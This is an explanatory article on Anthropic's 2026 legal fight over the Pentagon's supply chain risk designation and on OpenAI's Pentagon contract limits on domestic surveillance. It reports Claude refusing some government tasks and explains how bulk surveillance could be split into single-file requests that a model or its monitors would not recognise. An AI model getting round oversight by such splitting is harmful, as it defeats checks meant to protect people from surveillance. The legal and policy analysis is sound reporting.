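In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. It wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled that the government had punished the company illegally, while the other upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work.

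The court files are also the best public evidence of how much control a lab has over an agency that uses its models, and they show that Anthropic had much less control than the public argument suggested.

### Two years of defence and intelligence work

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), mostly from undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users. The department accessed these models through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies.

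The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. An Anthropic spokesman said agencies used Claude for "a wide variety of intelligence-related use cases", according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not similarly protect foreigners from surveillance, and it is unclear how it treated Americans' messages that agencies collect incidentally under Section 702.

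The department knew about both bans when it cleared Anthropic and signed the 2025 agreement. Lin found no record of anyone there describing the company as a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

### The demand for any lawful use

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two bans.

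On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to every lab that wanted to sell to the Pentagon. The strategy containing this instruction also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They traded draft contract language from December to March, and Lin described their exchanges as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

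Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

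Amodei refused in public on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### Anthropic's case for the surveillance ban

Anthropic mainly argued that a promise to obey the law gives Americans too little protection. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a point he also made in his January essay. For example, a model could analyse in bulk the commercially available data that agencies may already buy.

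The company also argued that Claude was not ready for such work. It had not trained or tested the model for mass surveillance, and it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. This argument is stronger for weapons, where a single mistake can kill someone, than for surveillance. It is also temporary, because better training could make Claude more reliable. The legal objection would remain even if Claude analysed Americans' records perfectly, and would probably matter more then.

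Anthropic stressed that it was asking for little. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The department could reject the terms and buy from someone else, as with any other product.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a company decide the matter. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, made the same argument in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026). He wrote that no company should dictate the terms of war, least of all a rich one with a political agenda, because that is the job of the federal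 government, including Congress. After Lin's ruling, he added in an AFPI statement that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

As a practical example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would mean that an officer in the middle of an operation had to wait for a private company's permission.

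The wording of the surveillance ban is also a problem, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning and people disagree about whether Section 702 qualifies. An analyst who used Claude to search the Section 702 database for an American's name might think the search was lawful and targeted, while Anthropic might think it broke the contract. The department would then have to accept the company's interpretation or delay the work while the two sides argued about it.

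"Veto" seems too strong a word for terms that a buyer can reject before signing. The word is fairer once the buyer depends on the product, and Claude was for some time the only AI model authorised for classified settings. But the department had accepted the same bans for two years, and it could have ended its dependence by switching suppliers, without designating Anthropic a risk.

### The penalties

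Trump posted his order on the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

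Agencies acted quickly. The office that manages federal staff blocked Claude, the State Department told employees to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury said it was ending all use of Claude. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. The company estimated that the full penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

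Hegseth signed the formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The department took its reasons mainly from a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

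The four measures have had different fates in court:

| Measure | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | The California court held it to be illegal retaliation and ruled that Anthropic should have an injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company | The California court held it illegal, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
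| Designation under a 2010 law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from work on the Pentagon's national security systems | The California court held it illegal |
| Designation under a 2018 law, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's information systems and from contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

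Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days to file there, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic challenged the other three measures before Judge Lin in San Francisco. She temporarily blocked them on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

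The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract, and she saw no reason to expect it would sabotage its own product. She wrote that on the government's reading, any supplier that asked difficult questions or held out for particular terms could become an adversary of the United States.

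The government's technical case had also weakened. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. A week later, Michael discussed only the risk of hidden changes in a future version. But the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and offered no evidence that its tests would miss such changes.

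Lin also found procedural faults. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law also requires the department to explain to Congress which milder measures it considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

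Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept limits on its use. She repeatedly noted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

In April, the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while they heard the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. In June, the department reviewed the designation and kept it, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

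On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They applied a 2018 law that is broader than the 2010 one. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use, and the definition doesn't mention an adversary.

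The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The judges concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

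At the hearing in May, the two judges had dwelt on AI's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude a "fundamental black box". The description is fair, but it also fits every other large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than its rivals in this respect. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

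Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). She therefore did not decide the free speech question. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing she said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

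Much of the disagreement about the 2018 law is over the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list based on the items before it, which here include sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. On that reading, a refusal that Anthropic announces in advance is not manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats. The majority's best reply is that a model trained to refuse a task denies the user a function, whatever its maker's motives.

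### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

The different statutes explain only part of the conflict, because both courts also ruled on the Constitution and reached opposite conclusions. The Washington majority concluded from the order of events that Anthropic's refusal of the clause had caused the penalties. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the department had still given it a large agreement, and the talks continued after Amodei published his essay in January. The penalties came only after Anthropic refused the clause.

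Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Anthropic had imposed its restrictions for as long as it had been engaged in advocacy, and the department had worked under them without complaint. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until after newspapers had reported the dispute.

The order of events can't settle the question, because the refusal and the publicity came at about the same time. Lin also argued that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by signing, because the department later said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. That seems doubtful, since Hegseth had made his threat conditional on Anthropic's answer. The penalties probably would not have happened without the refusal. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army couldn't use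 it for its accounts. Those measures look much more like punishment, and Lin had to judge them, while the Washington court did not.

The courts also disagreed about notice. The 2018 law lets the department act first and hear the company afterwards when national security is urgent, and the Washington majority thought Anthropic had received a fair chance to object. Lin saw no urgency, because she found the fear that Anthropic could interfere with installed models unfounded and the department controls when it installs new ones. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier, which held that the government should have warned Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

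### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

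The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but the other judges could build on the argument in Henderson's dissent.

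The government appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. It is not clear whether the government has appealed against her final judgment. There was no public sign of a settlement by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can deal with Anthropic in their other business.

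The outside briefs listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* show that the designation worried a wide range of people. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity supported Anthropic. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in July, also signed a brief supporting the company. AFPI's Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

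### Could Anthropic enforce its ban?

Anthropic had almost no way to find out whether the Pentagon was following its terms, though both sides spoke as if those terms would determine what the military could do with Claude. Lin found that the usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically.

| Protection | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse some harmful requests | Some of this training remains |
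| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Give each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | A long list of prohibited uses | A shorter list, with no direct way for Anthropic to check compliance |

Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor and is largely uninvolved in running it after that. Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An installed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can only offer a new version for the department to test. If analysts had used Claude Gov to profile millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an employee, a contractor or a journalist.

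Claude's training is the only protection that works without anyone at Anthropic monitoring its use. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden 2026) infers that Claude Gov would refuse less often than the ordinary model but could still refuse some requests, perhaps including those for mass surveillance. The documented refusals are poor evidence for this. The best-known refusal, in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

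Even a well-trained model would have trouble recognising mass surveillance. It might refuse to list everyone who attended a protest, but an analyst could ask it to summarise one person's records, and a program could repeat the request for a million people. Each copy of the model would process a single file, with no information about the other files or where the agency had obtained them.

An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. *When the Court Said Orwellian* cites a *Foreign Policy* report that places the operation in Venezuela, where the military used Claude through Palantir. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the penalties that he had no objection to it. Michael nevertheless listed the question among his reasons for calling the company a threat, and the Washington majority counted the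 resulting dispute in the government's favour. Other labs may now hesitate to ask such questions, even when they have no other way to see how an agency uses their models.

If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have withheld new models, ended its agreement or gone to court. These remedies are slow, and the installed model would have kept running until the department or its contractor removed it. Stronger technical control would have made the ban more credible but also confirmed the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could interfere with its operations. Anthropic's best defence against the claim that it might sabotage Claude was that it couldn't see or control what the department did with the model.

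### Was the Pentagon planning mass surveillance?

Neither court found that it was. Lin's detailed account of the evidence doesn't mention a planned surveillance programme, a set of Americans' records to be analysed or a surveillance request that Claude refused. Neither court had to decide whether using AI for mass surveillance would be legal.

The Pentagon's refusal to accept a ban on surveillance is weak evidence that it planned to conduct any. Its January policy applied to all restrictions in all AI contracts, so officials would have objected to Anthropic's terms even if nobody in the department was interested in surveillance. They also had principled reasons to reject a supplier's limits. Proof of a plan would have to be something more like the documents in which ICE described the social media activity it wanted to watch.

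The Pentagon's statement that it had no such intention isn't strong evidence either. A later Defense Secretary could change course without breaking a contract. The statement's meaning also depends on what officials count as mass surveillance. The NSA, which is part of the department, has bought records of Americans' internet traffic and regards the purchases as lawful. Officials could sincerely deny any interest in mass surveillance and still have a model analyse such records in bulk. The two sides may have disagreed more about whether this counts as mass surveillance than about whether the department would do it.

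Anthropic's refusal could at most have kept one company's models out of such work. Hegseth had told Amodei he had many other vendors. The refusal also didn't end Anthropic's dealings with the intelligence agencies. Lin cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April, but her order doesn't describe the terms.

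## Do OpenAI's contract terms rule out domestic surveillance?

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon probably forbids the most obvious kind of domestic surveillance, in which a military unit deliberately tracks particular Americans with data it has bought. It doesn't clearly forbid running a model over a huge dataset that happens to include Americans, which is closer to what critics fear. The answer also depends on parts of the contract that the public hasn't seen.

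### A deal made in days

Sam Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, on 25 February 2026, a day after Anthropic received its ultimatum. The two sides had a framework within 24 hours, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI accepted the wording allowing any lawful use, which Anthropic was resisting, and Altman announced the agreement on 27 February.

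The deal extended an earlier agreement to classified networks. The Pentagon's office for data and AI had announced that agreement, among others, the previous July (CDAO, 2025).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI quoted two paragraphs of the contract and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

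Many users and employees were unconvinced. EFF cites early reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent. Nolan reported that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store chart and that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the protections were probably ineffective and that some didn't seem to exist.

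Altman went back to Michael, and on 2 March Altman published two additional sentences for the contract. He told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### What the public can read

OpenAI has published one paragraph about lawful purposes and weapons, one about intelligence work, and the two March sentences. A little more came out in September, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages include a version of OpenAI's amendment dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section.

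No signed copy of the March sentences seems to be public, and outsiders can't read any definitions of the key words or the terms on which OpenAI could withdraw. This matters because one clause of a contract often limits what another appears to promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told one critic that she had no obligation to share its language.

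OpenAI told Biddle in September that its signed agreement contains the restrictions it announced. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't show how the contract defines those restrictions. Some secrecy is reasonable in an agreement about classified networks, though it's hard to see how publishing a definition of "surveillance" would help an enemy.

### Lawful surveillance and "unconstrained" monitoring

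The first sentence from March begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA. It then bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".

Suppose an Army unit legally buys web browsing records and asks the model to list Americans who visited an antiwar group's website. On the protective reading of the contract, the Pentagon must obey the law and, separately, must not use the model for domestic surveillance, so the request breaks the contract even if it is legal. EFF objects that the government has long treated mass surveillance as consistent with the law. Government lawyers could therefore read the clause's opening words about the law as an exception for anything legal, which would let the unit go ahead.

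The protective reading seems stronger under contract law, since courts try not to interpret a clause so that it adds nothing. But OpenAI weakened the case for it by telling the public that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract simply made this explicit. If both parties thought they were restating the law, a judge might conclude that the clause adds nothing to it.

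The February paragraph on intelligence is weaker. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The "authorities" are the surveillance laws and orders listed just before. A defender of the contract could argue that monitoring millions of people without suspicion is inherently unconstrained and therefore forbidden. EFF asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

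A military unit could, for example, scan the card payments of everyone living near a base each night, with a supervisor's approval and a rule that the results be deleted after 90 days. The Pentagon could call the approval and the deletion rule constraints, and OpenAI would have little basis in the published text to disagree. If a company had put the payment records on sale, the Pentagon could also deny that they were "private information", so the sentence might not cover the programme at all.

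### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), Jake Laperruque, a surveillance expert at the Center for Democracy & Technology, illustrates the problem with the word "intentionally". US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were Americans, he notes, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans.

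Suppose an analyst has an OpenAI model search the whole file for people who visit the same places as a foreign militia. A defender of the contract could argue that anyone who knowingly analyses a million Americans' movements has done so intentionally. The government's usual view is that it intends to find the militia and that the Americans are incidental, as under Section 702. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

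The critics have the better argument here because of how the government has used such words before. In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". A few months later, Snowden's documents showed that it did. OpenAI could have asked for a clause covering surveillance that the Pentagon knows will include Americans, whatever its purpose.

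The second March sentence records the department's understanding that the contract prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people. If the search turns up a phone in Michigan and the analyst asks the model where that phone has been for the past year, an ordinary reader would call this deliberate tracking. Laperruque notes, however, that the government has long used "surveillance" only for the collection of data. Under that usage, an official who searches for an American in a database the agency already holds isn't conducting surveillance, even if the search is deliberate.

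That argument is less persuasive for this sentence, which also mentions tracking and monitoring. The laws the contract cites don't generally define those words, so the words should keep their ordinary meaning. The Pentagon could still argue that both words imply watching someone over time, and that a single question about past movements doesn't count. That would be much harder to argue if an analyst checked the phone again every morning.

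### Commercially acquired data

The most valuable change OpenAI gained in March extends the ban to "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The original contract named only private information, which would have allowed analysis of location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, according to Axios. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the new text seemed a significant improvement, Nolan reported. He was right, because US law generally lets agencies buy and analyse such data, and this part of the contract appears to go further.

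Critics doubt that the Pentagon will read it that way. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the department might not consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The sentence is also worded as what the department "understands", not as a prohibition. This probably matters less, since a written understanding is good evidence of what the parties agreed.

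The phrase "identifiable information" could cause more trouble, because location files usually list phones by advertising codes, not names. An analyst might ask the model which phones were at a protest in Chicago and where each one spends the night. On the protective reading, this data is identifiable because a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner's address. The Pentagon could reply that the file is anonymous until somebody attaches a name. That argument was never strong, and it gets weaker as models get better at identifying people from scattered clues.

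When a user on X asked OpenAI's Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that this was false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on purchases of such data. Senator Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed vast amounts of Americans' data for years. Mulligan may have meant something narrower, but if OpenAI's negotiators believed the practice was illegal, they had less reason to write a careful ban on it.

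It is also puzzling that the Pentagon agreed. *The Atlantic* reported that Anthropic's talks collapsed on 27 February because the department still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans. Three days later the department accepted a sentence that seems to forbid such analysis. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The department may have cared mainly about who set the limits, or it may read the sentence narrowly enough to allow the analysis, and the published text is consistent with either explanation.

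Wolfie Christl, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats, warns in *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) that "opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems" can also magnify the harm from purchased data through errors and bias. The lab's note describes the deal as permitting "the gathering of bulk data from users", which is misleading if it means ChatGPT users, because nothing in the published terms gives the Pentagon access to their conversations.

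### Who counts as a U.S. person

The contract's ban on domestic surveillance names only U.S. persons and nationals. An Indian student in Texas on a temporary visa is not a "U.S. person" under FISA, so the ban would not cover her if the military used a model to study the movements of people near the Mexican border, parts of which the government has declared National Defense Areas. OpenAI could say that she still benefits from the contract's promise to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects many foreigners living in the United States. But that protection would depend on how the courts interpret the amendment.

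These terms don't protect non-Americans outside the United States. The February paragraph requires a "defined foreign intelligence purpose" for intelligence work involving private information, but sets no limit on how many foreigners the model may examine. The Pentagon could profile every adult in a foreign city without breaking any published clause on surveillance. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers were "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones". She was talking about military AI in general, but her point clearly applies to surveillance. OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance, although the company's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

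### The promise about the NSA

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services under the agreement. Mulligan named the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. If the promise holds, it excludes the agencies most likely to handle intercepted messages and purchased records. Laperruque calls the promise meaningful.

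The contract language OpenAI has published does not include the promise. OpenAI wrote only that the department had "affirmed" it. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained the promise, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. He was guessing, and the Pentagon had other AI suppliers for that work.

Suppose an NSA officer on a joint task force asks an Army colleague to run a search on OpenAI's service. A protective reading of the contract would treat this as indirect use by the NSA, but the Pentagon could say that the user is the Army. Laperruque asks what would prevent such requests, and OpenAI's published answers don't address this.

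Agencies may be able to get around the promise more easily by buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft, because a promise about OpenAI's contract may not cover those sales. Microsoft sells the models through its own cloud, and it announced in 2025 that the government had cleared this service for data at every classification level.

The exclusion can also end at any time. Altman said that serving the NSA would require a "follow-on modification", and the February deal was itself a modification of an older contract. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA with the right safeguards.

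Even in March, OpenAI had a customer close to the NSA. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reported a $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command staff on its AI platform. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, so the contract doesn't contradict the promise, but the two organisations work closely together and Paul Nakasone had led both. OpenAI didn't answer Poulson's question about a conflict of interest, and there is no public evidence that Nakasone helped to win the contract.

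### Could OpenAI detect a violation?

OpenAI says its terms are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it keeps more control over the model. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around a model), and involves staff with security clearances. This would be an advantage over Anthropic, which couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. A company that monitors all requests might notice a program repeating the same question about a million people, even if each request looked harmless.

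It is not known whether OpenAI may look at those requests. The contract's section on oversight would probably cover this, but it is blacked out. It is also unclear what happens if the filters block something lawful, since the contract allows "all lawful purposes". Altman told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

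The Pentagon has tried to reduce such refusals. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a document the government had released as a final contract. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft and never agreed to it. The denial is specific, and OpenAI would be embarrassed if the signed contract contradicted it. But the government has redacted the matching section of the 27 February text, so outsiders cannot check.

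The cleared staff are also less like inspectors than OpenAI's announcement might suggest. Under the February amendment, OpenAI engineers help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send the engineers to "warfighting support settings". An engineer in that position might notice misuse, but she would depend on the unit's goodwill to do her job, and secrecy rules would stop her from telling the public. OpenAI says its safety researchers will also be involved, but does not say what they can see or block.

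OpenAI's claim that the contract guards against future changes in the law is also doubtful. It says the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so loosening them later would not weaken the contract. But the published text gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It cites the surveillance laws by their ordinary titles. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" is part of the title, and Congress has amended that law many times. The published text therefore doesn't tie the contract to the current versions of these laws, though an unpublished clause may.

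OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would first have to be confident of winning an argument over the word "intentionally", and it would know what the government had done to Anthropic. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the March changes, similarly wrote that the world shouldn't have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety. He wanted democratic institutions to settle the rules before those agencies got access.

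### Developments since March

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in July that his department had disclosed almost nothing else about the terms. She asked whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance, and whether the department used AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. Direct answers would settle much of the argument over OpenAI's clauses.

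The NSA has become more interested in commercial models. The Decoder reported that it has set up a task force with Cyber Command to assess how to run them safely on the most secret networks, mainly because new models are so good at finding security flaws. In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency also has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing of new models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from using it to read intercepted messages, but both require access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has signed a separate agreement with the NSA.

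OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced in September that federal, state, local and tribal governments could get licences without the usual fee of $15 per user per month, and pay half price for usage. The March sentences are terms of a Pentagon contract, so they don't bind a city police force, which would have to follow OpenAI's general usage policy and any additional terms in its own contract.

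### What other companies accepted

OpenAI's published limits look fairly strong compared with its competitors', though the comparison is uneven because OpenAI has published more. None of the Google or xAI documents released to The Intercept contains an oversight section, but Biddle was still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

| Company | What US defence agencies may do | Known limit on surveillance | Company's control over use |
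|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons | Says it runs its own safeguards; details secret |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Domestic mass surveillance "should not" happen | Reportedly no veto |
| xAI | Any lawful purpose | None known | Not known |
| Microsoft | Lawful operational use | None known in this agreement | Not known |
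| Meta | Download its Llama models and run them | General rules that defer to the law | Almost none once an agency has a copy |

Google has changed its position most. In 2018, after employees protested and several resigned, it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It then published AI principles that included its pledge on surveillance. When it dropped the pledge in 2025, two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

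In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. Google confirmed a deal for such work a day later, The Next Web reported. Fortune (2026) compared this with the Maven protest and concluded that employees had lost much of their power. Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon drone competition in February after an ethics review, so such reviews can apparently still stop some projects.

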